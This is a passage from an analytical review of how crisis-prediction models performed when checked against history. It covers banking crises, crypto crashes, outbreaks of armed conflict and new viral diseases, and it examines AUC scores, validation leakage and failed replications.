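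Most tests on past data use figures that statisticians have since revised. For France and Britain, Fouliard and colleagues also ran a version using only figures as they stood at the time. They lost half their variables, including all the credit and housing data, because nobody had kept the original versions for long enough. The French alarm then came one quarter later, the AUC fell to 0.84, and new false alarms appeared in 2014 and 2018. Fouliard and colleagues blame the missing variables more than the revisions, which seems right but is hard to check.

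The United States and Spain are missing from the results because neither had a systemic crisis early in the dataset for the method to learn from. The method therefore couldn't be tested on the United States, where the 2008 crisis began.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Most of the disagreement is about validation. Both Beutel and colleagues and Bluwstein and colleagues tested a random forest against a logit, and their AUCs line up like this:

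| Test | Random forest | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues, in-sample | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| Beutel and colleagues, recursive, 2005–2016 | 0.521 | 0.852 |
| Bluwstein and colleagues, cross-validation | 0.855 | 0.822 |
| Bluwstein and colleagues, recursive, 1946–2016 | 0.792 | 0.789 |

The forest wins when the test lets it learn from later years, and loses or ties when it has to forecast. Bluwstein and colleagues report that none of the differences between methods in their recursive test was statistically significant, including the 0.833 of the best performer, a neural network. They still prefer cross-validation for their main results, since a recursive test has too few crises to separate the models. That is a fair point about statistical power, but it doesn't make cross-validation a test of forecasting. (Political scientists have had the same trouble with models of civil war.)

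Bluwstein and colleagues showed how easily cross-validation can go wrong. In one check, they replaced a worldwide indicator, such as global credit growth, with shuffled values that carried no economic information but were the same for every country in a given year. Trees trained on that variable alone reached an AUC of 0.82 because they had learned to identify the year, and most of the countries had a crisis in 2008. The published model avoids this by averaging each global indicator over all the other countries. With that version, the same check on the real global indicators gave AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.62.

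Validation doesn't explain everything, because the forest did much worse in one recursive test than in the other. Quarterly data may be part of the reason, since neighbouring quarters of the same boom are nearly identical, which makes the trees in a forest too similar for averaging to help much. Bluwstein and colleagues used annual data, included the yield curve and global credit, and rebalanced the training data so that crisis and quiet years were equally common. They tried two ways of rebalancing and reported the better result for each model, which slightly overstates the performance of all of them. With so many differences at once, it's impossible to say which matters most.

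The studies also drop different years. Bluwstein and colleagues removed each crisis year and the four years after it, both world wars, 1933 to 1939, and any year with missing data, which left 1,249 of 2,499 observations. The exclusions are reasonable because an economy in a slump looks nothing like one heading for a crisis. But a supervisor must make judgements in those years too, and the test doesn't show how the model would behave in them.

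Researchers disagree even about which crises to count and when they began. The American savings and loan crisis starts in 1984 in one of these datasets and in 1988 in another, and Fouliard and colleagues count no systemic American crisis in that period.

### How new was 2008?

The success of the old logit weights suggests that 2008 was mostly a familiar kind of crisis. Credit and house prices had run far above trend in many of the countries that suffered, as they had in the Nordic countries and Japan two decades earlier. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the BIS had already argued in 2002 that credit and asset prices rising together were a warning sign for banks.

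But the 2008 crisis also had new features. Banks had packaged mortgages into securities and sold them around the world, so losses reached countries that had seen no boom. Bluwstein and colleagues note that credit was shrinking relative to GDP in Germany and Switzerland before 2008, but that both still had a crisis because their banks were heavily exposed abroad. Of the periods they examined, 2008 was the only one for which global credit growth was by far the most important predictor.

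Bluwstein and colleagues also ran what is probably the closest equivalent in finance to the FourCastNet experiment. In one version of their cross-validation, they kept all observations from the same year in the same fold, along with the two years before each crisis. The model had to assess 2006 and 2007 without having trained on data from any country in either year. The trees' AUC fell to 0.77, from 0.88 when observations were grouped only by year and 0.87 when they were grouped only by crisis. Bluwstein and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the 2008 crisis, because the model could no longer learn from some countries that global credit mattered and apply this to others. The training data still included years after the crisis, so even this test was easier than forecasting.

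The recursive forecasts seem to contradict this, since the same kind of model had an AUC of 0.870 for 2004 to 2016 without any earlier example of 2008. The likely explanation is that this AUC compares observations only within those 13 years. Fifteen of the 17 countries had a crisis that began in 2008, so a model could score well by rating 2006 and 2007 as more dangerous than the years around them, with much less need to distinguish between countries.

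This also helps to explain why the logit succeeded and Rose and Spiegel's models failed. The build-up in countries with large booms, such as Spain, was similar enough to earlier ones for old models to detect. How the damage would spread across 107 countries depended on financial links that had few precedents, and the usual national indicators captured little of this, so for a supervisor in Germany 2008 was closer to a new kind of crisis.

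### The pandemic and the 2023 bank runs

The shock of 2020 came from outside the financial system, and no credit indicator could have contained information about the virus. Fouliard and colleagues say their method cannot predict a type of crisis that has never happened, such as a cyberattack or a pandemic, "unless it correlates with characteristics of past crises".

Such a case is hard to score. In March 2020 investors rushed to sell even US government bonds, and central banks bought enormous quantities to keep markets working. Few large banks failed, so by the usual definitions most rich countries had a severe recession but no systemic banking crisis. A banking model that showed low risk in 2019 was therefore right, although it gave no warning of the recession. If 2020 were counted as a crisis, the false alarm for France in 2018 would be scored as correct because it came within three years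 of the event, even though the model had no information about the pandemic.

Missing the bank runs of 2023 is harder to excuse, because the underlying problem was old. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Online banking and depositors who knew each other helped make the run faster than earlier ones. The savings and loan associations had also been hurt by holding long-term assets when short-term rates jumped, and their crisis is one of the six that Bluwstein and colleagues' trees missed.

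Data on individual banks would have been more useful here than national totals. *Failing Banks*, which covers American banks from 1863 to 2024, concludes that failures are highly predictable from simple accounting figures, because failing banks show mounting losses and rely increasingly on expensive funding. Silicon Valley Bank only partly fit that pattern. Accounting rules allowed it to value many of its bonds at their purchase price, so about $15 billion of losses, nearly as much as its equity, appeared only in the notes to its accounts. A model fitted to reported capital could not detect these losses, although they were visible to an analyst who read the notes.

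### An index that flagged all four crypto-era crises

Cryptocurrencies are a cleaner case of new institutions. TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Holders could always swap it for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna, which the system created on demand. In May 2022 holders lost confidence and swapped in huge numbers. The resulting surge in the supply of Luna made its price collapse, and about $40 billion in value was lost within three days. The lender Celsius and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital failed soon afterwards, and the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November.

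*ASRI* (Farzulla and Maksakov, 2026) presents a risk index for this market and tests it on those three episodes and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The index is a weighted average of four scores, which cover stablecoins, the liquidity of decentralised lending, contagion from traditional markets and regulatory opacity. It flagged all four crises when its alarm thresholds were set using only data from before each one.

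The apparent success with a new kind of crisis came with many false alarms. For the first two episodes, the alarm was on for 47–59% of the index's history, and only 11–13% of the flagged days were correct. A fixed threshold caught three of the four episodes and missed Terra. Its average lead time was about 19 days, or about five with a more responsive version of one component.

Farzulla and Maksakov report that the VIX, a standard measure of how volatile investors expect American shares to be, separated crisis days from quiet ones just as well as their index did (an AUC of 0.875 against 0.866). When they checked one of their own statistical tests, about 60% of arbitrarily chosen dates passed as "crises" at a threshold that should have let through 5%. They present the index as a way to describe past stress, not as a proven warning system.

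All four episodes fell within a year in which interest rates were rising fast and investors were nervous about nearly everything. The VIX, an old indicator, therefore picked up the general strain that exposed these new failures, but it would not have identified Terra's design as the weak point. The index also correctly gave no alarm in February 2025, when thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. It was the largest such theft in history, but the loss did not spread.

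### Newer work, and the case against relying on AI

Recent BIS research has moved towards more frequent events. *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how severe stress might become in three American markets over the following months. Random forests had up to 27% lower error than simple statistical benchmarks, with the largest gains in forecasts three to twelve months ahead. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to forecast dysfunction in currency trading 60 working days ahead. When the estimated risk rises, the network shows which variables are responsible, and a language model searches for news that might explain the rise.

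Models have far more data to learn from on market stress than on banking crises, which may be why flexible methods do better here. The second system also divides the work sensibly, because a language model can read about dangers that the dataset doesn't cover. Neither result is much evidence of how these systems would handle a crisis that starts where nobody is collecting data.

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, think this weakness is fundamental. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations and the impact on financial stability* (2023), they argue that AI suits tasks with plenty of data, clear goals and stable rules, such as checking whether a bank complies with regulations. Systemic crises have none of these features, since a typical rich country has one roughly every 43 years and each differs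 in its details from the last. The goals also change during a crisis, when governments may suspend laws or rescue firms they had promised to let fail, so past decisions are a poor guide to what the authorities will want next.

They also raise a problem that more data would not fix. Banks look for risks where supervisors are not looking, so a system trained on known weaknesses pushes risk towards unknown ones. This is a version of the Lucas critique in which banks deliberately exploit gaps in supervision. It suggests that the next crisis will resemble the training data less than it would by chance.

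The test results support only part of this argument. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that crises share deep causes, such as too much borrowing and a rush for safe assets when trust fails. The logit's performance before 2008 shows that a simple model can learn signs of excessive borrowing from old crises and apply them to a new one. Their argument is much stronger for triggers and channels of contagion, and for crises such as those of 1974 or 2023, in which the danger was concentrated in one part of the system. It also applies more to flexible models than to simple ones, since the random forest could detect subtle patterns in the same data, but the patterns it found did not last.

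In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann warn that if many firms let similar AI systems manage their money, those systems could all sell at once, and a run that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. The closest precedents are brief crashes caused by simpler trading programs. A model updated once a quarter would be no help in such a run, and its training data would contain nothing about how the AI systems behave under severe stress.

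## Conflict models tested on past data and in live forecasting

Researchers have far more outbreaks of armed conflict to learn from than banking crises, because small outbreaks of violence are common and datasets record them by month and place. Several groups also publish forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, a stricter test than a backtest. But most outbreaks happen where people were fighting recently, so a model can score very well and still be useless for anticipating a war in a peaceful country.

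### The conflict trap

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, counted an outbreak whenever a country went from a month without battle deaths to a month with at least one. Their data, which cover more than 190 countries from 1989, contain 2,112 outbreaks. Just after violence stops, the chance of a new outbreak the next month is close to 40%. The monthly risk falls to about 0.5% after two years of peace and 0.2% after ten. Researchers call this pattern the conflict trap.

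Almost 90% of the outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence. A rule that flagged every country with a battle death in the past two years would catch all of these but miss every outbreak in a country that had been at peace for longer. The definition of an outbreak somewhat exaggerates this conflict trap, because the first death after even a one-month lull in a long war counts as a new outbreak.

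Mueller and Rauh call an outbreak a hard case if the country has had no battle deaths for at least ten years. Most hard cases are familiar kinds of conflict in a new place, such as the start of an insurgency or a terror campaign, so the training data usually contain similar events from other countries.

### Forecasting first outbreaks from the news

Statistics on poverty or political institutions change slowly and come out late, so Mueller and Rauh used news. They collected more than 4 million articles that mention a country or its capital in the headline or first paragraph. About four-fifths came from BBC Monitor, which translates local media from over 150 countries. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, sorted the text into 30 topics such as terror, trade and religion. This gave them each topic's share of a country's news in each month.

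A random forest combined these shares with three measures of conflict history, namely the months since the last battle death, since the last month with 50 deaths, and since the last month with 500. Mueller and Rauh tested it with a recursive backtest from February 2005 to August 2020. They refitted both the topic model and the forest every month. These are the AUCs:

| Information used | All cases | Hard cases |
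|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all cases, adding news to three measures of past violence did not improve the forecasts. In the hard cases, forecasts from those three measures alone were barely better than guessing, and all of the predictive skill came from the news. The combined model's 95% confidence interval in hard cases is 0.71 to 0.86, which is imprecise but clearly better than chance.

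Terror took up almost twice as large a share of the news before a hard outbreak as in peaceful months. Less obviously, stories about the economy, trade and transport became rarer before outbreaks. The trees in the forest tended to split first on conflict history and further down on news topics, which could separate countries with similar histories. Adding 60 commodity prices, child mortality and political institutions did not reliably improve the forecasts.

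Even with an AUC of 0.79, most alarms are false when outbreaks are this rare. The 2019 version of Mueller and Rauh's *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* reports precision (the share of alarms that are right) for forecasts of an outbreak within a year. When the threshold was set to catch 10–50% of outbreaks, precision was about 50–60% across all cases and 10–20% in hard cases. In hard cases, a government would therefore get about four to nine false alarms for each correct one and still miss at least half of the outbreaks. This is much better than chance, since outbreaks occur in fewer than 1% of quarters in such countries.

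A single death is enough to count as an outbreak, so most of these outbreaks are not wars. Mueller and Rauh also forecast conflicts with at least 50 deaths in a quarter, and precision in hard cases was again 10–20%. But hard cases in that test only required ten years without violence on that scale, so smaller clashes could already be under way.

The model's errors differed by country. Its estimate for Lesotho rose during the political crisis of 2014, when soldiers fired shots in an apparent coup attempt, but the data recorded no outbreak afterward. It gave no warning of the violence in Belarus in August 2020. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk was high for a long period before violence began. A forecaster working month by month would count this as a string of false alarms, though a diplomat would find the warning useful.

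### When prevention pays

Mueller and Rauh then asked whether forecasts this imprecise are worth acting on. Their answer extends the cost rule for alarm thresholds to interventions that can fail. If an outbreak costs D, and an intervention costs I and works with probability q, acting on a risk of r saves r × q × D on average, so it pays when

r > I / (q × D)

In their main example, an outbreak costs $100 billion, a month of intervention costs $1 billion, and a quarter of interventions work. The formula gives a threshold of 4%. Mueller and Rauh searched for the cutoff that would have minimized total costs in their backtest and got 4.7%. At that cutoff, there would be about 25 interventions a month, 16% of them just before an outbreak. The average intervention therefore saves about $4 billion, and the total saving over the test period is $13 trillion. If only 5% of interventions work, the threshold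 rises to about 20%, interventions fall to around ten a month, and the total saving shrinks to $1 trillion.

Mueller and Rauh are right that it can make sense to act on alarms that are usually wrong, but their dollar figures are much less convincing. They cite a World Bank estimate that Syria's civil war cost the country $226 billion in lost output from 2011 to 2016, and note that lost output is only part of a war's cost. They then assume a cost of $100 billion, nearly half that estimate, for every outbreak, including those with a single death. At that rate, the 2,112 outbreaks in the data would have cost about $211 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. If the average outbreak costs $10 billion and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes 40%, which few countries outside the conflict trap would ever reach.

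Prevention is also most difficult to justify month by month in hard cases. A 15% chance of an outbreak within a year averages a little over 1% a month, which is below even the 4% threshold. Mueller and Rauh report that some hard cases exceeded their cutoff, and note that preventing a first outbreak also keeps a country out of the trap. The case for acting depends heavily on how long an intervention's effect lasts. If $1 billion buys a year of protection instead of a month, acting on a 15% annual risk saves $3.75 billion on average.

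### Hot spots in Colombia and Indonesia

Forecasts for whole countries might fail because they are too coarse, so Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) chose two countries with unusually good local data for *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*. They predicted violence a year ahead in Colombia's 1,023 municipalities and in Indonesian subdistricts with a median population of about 22,000. For each place they had hundreds of indicators, including terrain, ethnic and religious mix, crops, mines, rainfall, election results and detailed records of earlier violence.

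The models were very good at finding hot spots, places with at least five violent incidents in a year. A performance-weighted average of four machine-learning methods had an AUC of 0.94 in Indonesia and 0.92 in Colombia. LASSO, a form of logit that drops weak indicators, did about as well as the more complicated methods.

However, the models mostly identified places that are always dangerous. In Indonesia, models using only indicators that never change, such as how rugged the land is, predicted hot spots with an AUC of 0.92. Models using only changing indicators reached 0.87. Adding events such as natural disasters and swings in commodity prices rarely helped. When Bazzi and colleagues tried to predict whether a place would be more violent than its own average in a given year, the models did poorly.

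A model can have a high AUC without any information about timing. Suppose 10 of 100 towns each have violence in half of all years, with five of them violent in any given year, and the other 90 never have any. A fixed list of the ten dangerous towns has an AUC of about 0.97 every year, although it can't be used to predict which five will be violent next. The AUCs for sharp increases in violence, 0.84 in Indonesia and 0.80 in Colombia, have the same weakness. Bazzi and colleagues think they mainly reflect which places are prone to such increases.

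The models did better when Bazzi and colleagues trained them on some places and tested them on others, using data from all years. In that test, data on changing conditions such as weather and prices usually improved the predictions. Bazzi and colleagues suspect that the models had too few years of data to learn the effects of such shocks, because the shocks in the test year often looked unlike any in the training years. Similarly, in the cross-validation results for 2008, models forecast the crisis much better when they could learn from other countries in the same year. Longer records should help, but they will take years to collect.

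### Gains from machine learning that disappeared

In 2016 *Political Analysis* published a paper by David Muchlinski and three colleagues which reported that random forests predicted civil wars much better than logit models. Their forest supposedly identified 9 of 20 civil wars in new data, while the logits found none. The paper became influential. Two teams then independently found problems with it, according to the journal's editor (Gill 2018, *Adventures in Replication*).

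One of the teams, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (*How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, 2018), read Muchlinski and colleagues' paper alongside its code. Muchlinski and colleagues had used cross-validation to choose the best version of their model, but then reported how well that version fitted its own training data. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found a worse problem in the supposed test on new data, where the code drew 737 probabilities at random from the earlier predictions and attached them to the new cases. The new dataset lacked some of the model's variables, so a real test on it was impossible.

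Neunhoeffer and Sternberg tested the forest properly, training it on 1945–1989 and applying it to 1990–2000. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all possible catch rates. A model that guesses would score the base rate. The forest scored 0.43 with the original paper's method and 0.07 in the proper test.

They also showed how easily such errors can make a model with no skill appear to have some. They generated 2,000 cases, 5% of them crises, with 90 indicators unrelated to the outcome. Because crises are so rare, researchers often discard most of the quiet cases before training. If they do this before splitting the data for cross-validation, the test cases are also artificially balanced. On the random data, this mistake produced scores well above the model's true performance, while discarding quiet cases only from the training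 portion produced accurate scores.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four contained leakage, and they were the only four to report that complex machine learning outperformed logit. In three, the researchers had filled in missing values using training and test data together, or had reused a dataset prepared that way. A filled-in figure for a country's income can then carry information about whether a war followed. The fourth used proxies for the outcome as predictors.

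After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. The fourth was by Yu Wang, who had also written one of the two critiques of the 2016 article, so even people looking for this kind of mistake can make it.

Small samples are another problem, and nine of the 12 papers compared models without giving any measure of uncertainty. One of the nine tested its model on only 11 civil wars and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that result.

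These corrections do not undermine Mueller and Rauh's result, because their recursive backtest never used later months to train the model. They also found that a logit given the same news topics performed well. The improvement in hard cases came mainly from adding news data rather than from using a more flexible model. As with banking crises, the choice of method seems to matter less than the choice of indicators and a test that keeps later data out of training.

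Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) found that models using only recent violence to predict future violence matched or beat more complex ones in several countries, while adding slow-changing social and economic conditions often helped little or made the forecasts worse. They argue that fighting leads to more fighting and comes in bursts, so recent violence is the best predictor. This may well be right for wars in progress, but it doesn't help predict a country's first outbreak, because there is no recent violence to use.

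### ViEWS and its live forecasts

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), developed mainly at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has published monthly forecasts since July 2018. At first it covered Africa, forecasting up to three years ahead for whole countries and for squares about 55 km wide. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2021) compared the forecasts published up to December 2019 with what happened. They were roughly as accurate as the team's earlier tests on data from 2015–2017 had suggested.

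This is reassuring about backtests, at least when researchers run them carefully. It is weaker evidence about forecasting new wars, because the pattern of conflict in Africa hardly changed over those 18 months. The longest forecasts that could be checked, 18 months ahead, also came from a single month's run.

Hegre and colleagues separately examined the original system's errors when it was trained on data up to 2015 and tested on 2016–2018. It overestimated the risk that existing conflicts would continue and underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful, such as Eritrea. The conflict trap produces these errors in a model that relies heavily on past violence.

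Hegre and colleagues' revised system combines 16 models. Some use slow-changing conditions, such as political institutions and poverty, which matter more in forecasts several years ahead. Others use monthly data on protests, coups, elections and drought to detect rising tension. One is trained only on outbreaks instead of on all months with fighting. It performs badly overall, because most months of conflict belong to wars already in progress, but it is the best at identifying the first month of a new war. The system weights each model by its past performance, so this one can contribute without making the combined forecast less accurate.

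For 2016–2018, the revised system improved the Brier score for conflicts involving a government from 0.097 to 0.075 and the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.838 to 0.864. Both scores cover all countries, so they do not measure how much the forecasts for peaceful countries improved. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the team had diagnosed the old system's mistakes on the same three years.

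### Tigray, Ukraine and Sudan

Three of the deadliest wars of the 2020s began in countries where people were already fighting. Ethiopia had an insurgency in Oromia before the government sent troops into Tigray in November 2020. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas since 2014. Sudan had seen years of violence in Darfur before its army and a powerful paramilitary force went to war with each other in April 2023. So none of these wars was a hard case in Mueller and Rauh's sense. They were surprising because of their size and, in Ukraine and Sudan, because of who was fighting.

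In early 2020 Hegre and colleagues published ViEWS forecasts for the next three years, based on data up to December 2019. They expected Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo to remain the most conflict-prone countries in Africa. They also pointed to high risks in Cameroon, Burkina Faso and Mozambique, and rising risks in Egypt and Sudan. Their discussion did not single out Ethiopia, where the Tigray war began ten months later. That doesn't mean ViEWS rated Ethiopia as safe, and the system continued to update its forecasts every month.

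The warning about Sudan looks better in hindsight, but it counts only as a partial success. The forecast period ended in December 2022, four months before the war, and the earlier version of ViEWS had repeatedly rated Sudan as high-risk in 2017 and 2018, in months when no conflict was recorded. A system that often rates a country as dangerous will eventually be right about it, so one correct warning is little evidence that it can identify the year.

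Forecasts of whether deaths will pass a low threshold don't predict how large a conflict will be. Ukraine was outside the area these forecasts covered, but it illustrates the problem. A forecast of at least one battle death there in the next month would have been easy to get right for most of the eight years before the invasion, and would also have been correct in February 2022. Under Mueller and Rauh's rules, the invasion would not even count as an outbreak if someone had died in the Donbas the month before. ViEWS used a higher threshold of 25 deaths a month for its country forecasts, but that still puts a skirmish between rebels and soldiers in the same category as a war that kills tens of thousands.

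### Forecasting how many people will die

ViEWS has since run competitions to forecast the number of deaths. In the first, teams gave a single figure for how much violence would rise or fall. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) notes that such forecasts often struggle to beat simple rules. In a later competition, teams gave a full probability distribution, so they could forecast no deaths as the most likely outcome and still give some probability to a massacre.

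Mittermaier and colleagues entered a system that first estimates the chance of any deaths in a square and then the number of deaths. As a test, they forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data that ended three months before that year began. They also submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the events, and ViEWS tracks these forecasts on a public leaderboard. Across three scores, the system beat simple benchmark forecasts built from each place's conflict history in nearly every comparison, but the differences were tiny in absolute terms.

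The rarity of violence explains much of this. The competition covers 13,110 squares in Africa and the Middle East, and in an average month fewer than 0.4% of them, or about 52, have any deaths. One of the competition's scores is the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual number of deaths, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Take a square with a probability p of 10 deaths and otherwise none. A forecaster who reports those probabilities scores 10p(1 − p) on average, and one who always forecasts zero scores 10p. The better forecast therefore improves the score by a fraction p. If p is 0.4%, perfect knowledge of the risk is worth an improvement of 0.4% over ignoring it. (The competition also uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes a confident forecast of zero much more heavily when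 people die.)

Mittermaier and colleagues tested the scores on simulated forecasts and concluded that small differences in score can reflect large differences in forecast quality. When they ranked the models country by country, the benchmarks did better in countries without violence. Their own models did clearly better when they counted only countries and years with violence, but that comparison favours whichever model predicts more violence, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. So their system is probably better than the benchmarks at describing existing conflicts, but these rankings are not good evidence that it can anticipate new ones.

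### Models and human analysts

People have a mixed record of anticipating the same wars. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019, and much of the outside world still regarded him as a peacemaker when the Tigray war began a year later. American officials publicly warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine for weeks beforehand, after watching more than 100,000 troops gather near the border. The troops were direct evidence of preparations for this war, so analysts didn't need a statistical pattern from earlier ones. The models described here have no indicator that measures such preparations.

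The warning about Ukraine does not show that analysts forecast better than models. People remember it because it was correct, and intelligence agencies do not publish a probability for every country every month, so outsiders cannot count their misses and false alarms. A fair comparison would score every answer from people and models to the same questions on the same dates. Forecasting tournaments do this and now include language models, but researchers have mostly compared the conflict systems described here with simple statistical benchmarks.

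The models also depend on human judgement more than is apparent from their scores. One of the 16 models in ViEWS uses the monthly warnings of the International Crisis Group, whose analysts follow individual countries. Mueller and Rauh's forecasts for peaceful countries rely on what journalists chose to report. *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (2026) recommends using conflict forecasts to assess risk, alongside qualitative analysis. The evidence supports combining them in this way. A model can rank nearly 200 countries every month, including quiet ones that people might overlook, and an analyst can then look for troop movements or a split in the army in the countries ranked highest.

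## Warning systems for new diseases in practice

In disease surveillance, programs already scan news and health data for signs of an outbreak, and epidemiologists decide which signs matter. Early warning of a new disease involves several tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Before an outbreak, researchers can rank animal viruses by how likely they are to infect people. Once people fall ill, surveillance systems are meant to detect the outbreak quickly. After that, forecasters estimate how many more people will fall ill.

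### Ranking viruses from their genomes

Scientists discover animal viruses much faster than they can study them, and often have only a virus's genome to work with. Mollentze, Babayan and Streicker (2021), in *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences*, trained a model to estimate from the genome alone whether a virus can infect humans. They used one genome from each of 861 virus species in 36 families. A species counted as human-infecting if researchers had found its genetic material in a person.

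The indicators describe a genome's composition, such as which pairs of letters are rare and how closely its sequence patterns resemble those of human genes. Human immune defences target viruses with some of these patterns, so viruses that can infect people may share features even if they are distantly related. The model used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

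The model's AUC was 0.773, compared with about 0.6 or less for models that used only how closely a virus was related to human-infecting ones. A laboratory that tested viruses in the order the model ranked them would find half of the human-infecting species after testing 23% of the total. With rankings based on relatedness, it would need to test at least 40%.

At the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, the model caught 70.5% of human-infecting viruses and wrongly flagged 29.5% of the others. About 30% of the species in the dataset infect humans, so roughly half of the model's positive results would be correct. If only 5% of newly discovered viruses could infect people, just 11% of its positive results would be correct. When Mollentze and colleagues applied the model to 645 other viruses found in animals or insects, it rated 313 as high or very high risk, a long list for laboratories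 to test.

They also tested whether the model could have flagged SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, without training on the 2003 SARS virus or any of its close relatives. It rated SARS-CoV-2 as high risk, which was a real but modest success. The model rated the 2003 virus as only medium risk, like most of the 62 related genomes in the test, and the uncertainty ranges for all of them overlapped.

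### Viruses from unfamiliar families

Two virus families in the later test were missing from the training data. The model rated 39 of 45 human viruses in one family as high or very high risk, but none of the six in the other. Since all of these viruses came from people, a model that rated every virus in the first family as high risk would have done just as well there.

Reddy, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information*, ran a stricter test. They corrected and extended the data, then trained eight models on different divisions of the viruses:

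| Division of the data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Viruses assigned at random, so most families appear in both training and test sets | 0.78 |
| Close to the original division, with a different mix of families in each set | 0.66 |
| No family in both sets | 0.50 |

When the test families were entirely new, the models performed at about chance level. Reddy and colleagues didn't use exactly the same method as Mollentze and colleagues, and none of their models matched the original model's score on its later test set, so the original might do somewhat better on new families. Still, the result is strong evidence that such models have not learned general rules of human infection.

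It may matter less in practice. Reddy and colleagues point out that the next virus to infect people will more likely come from a family already known to infect humans or related animals, as SARS-CoV-2 did. The random division is the more realistic test for those viruses.

The shortage of data will be hard to fix. *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* estimates that the data behind such models cover less than 1% of vertebrate viruses, and *The future of zoonotic risk prediction* notes that only a few hundred viruses are known to have passed from animals to people. The second paper also predicts that models that capture a biological mechanism will handle unfamiliar viruses better than models that rely on similarity, but notes that it can be hard to tell which kind a model is.

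A virus can also infect people without being able to cause a pandemic. *Through an ecological lens* gives the example of West Nile virus, which infects thousands of Americans a year but which mosquitoes spread mainly among birds. Mollentze and colleagues say that their model does not predict whether a virus will spread between people or how severe the disease will be.

Other rankings do include such information, which creates a different problem. SpillOver, a tool published in 2021, scores viruses on a list of risk factors. *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction* argues that some of these factors become known only after a virus has infected people, so the tool's high scores for known human viruses are partly circular. Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued this kind of leakage. Without those factors, viruses not known to have infected humans replace eight of the original top ten.

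### Predicting how a virus will escape immunity

Once a virus is spreading, it can mutate so that antibodies from vaccines or earlier infections no longer stop it. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, tested how well someone could have predicted those mutations for SARS-CoV-2 from data available before 2020. Their method, EVEscape, scores each possible mutation by multiplying three estimates:

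P(escape) = P(virus still functions) × P(antibodies can reach the site) × P(mutation disrupts binding)

EVEscape's first estimate comes from a neural network trained on the proteins of related coronaviruses, which has learned which changes persist through evolution. The second comes from the protein's shape, and the third from how much the mutation changes the protein's electric charge and tendency to repel water. Unlike laboratory tests of escape, EVEscape doesn't need antibodies from people who have been infected or vaccinated.

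Thadani and colleagues focused on the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. By May 2023, half of the mutations in EVEscape's top 10% had each appeared more than 100 times in a global database. The figure for laboratory experiments was 46%, even though they used antibodies collected up to 17 months into the pandemic. EVEscape's top 10% also contained 66% of the most common mutations, while a random ranking would have captured about 10%.

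These results are impressive for a model that was not trained on data from the virus, but the model does not predict when a mutation will appear. By December 2020, only 3% of its top predictions had come true. The share kept rising as the virus continued to mutate and more people became immune. The researchers also designed the method after learning much about the virus's evolution, although they trained the network only on older data.

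Later checks mostly support EVEscape as a tool for the first months of a pandemic. Youssef, Gurev and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution*, applied a stricter standard. They found that 33% of the mutations in its top 5% had appeared in more than 1,000 viral strains, compared with 15% of those predicted by early laboratory experiments. (Several of them had helped to build EVEscape.)

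*Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees* (Specht, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared EVEscape with models trained on data from the pandemic itself. A simple statistical model learned from data up to 1 January 2021 how often each site changes and which substitutions are common. It beat EVEscape by 30–33% at identifying new mutations that later became widespread. In a broader test that also counted mutations already seen, the paper's own neural network beat EVEscape with data only up to 1 April 2020. However, the data already included more than 28,000 sequences by then, and few outbreaks would produce so many so quickly.

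EVEscape also benefited from the many coronaviruses that scientists had already sequenced. *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses* reports that current mutation models are unreliable for more than half of the viruses that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers priority pandemic threats.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known attempt to detect outbreaks with a learned model began in 2008. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with official figures on the share of American doctor visits for flu-like illness. They kept the 45 terms that tracked those figures best and used them to estimate current flu levels one to two weeks before the official numbers came out. On data not used to fit the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

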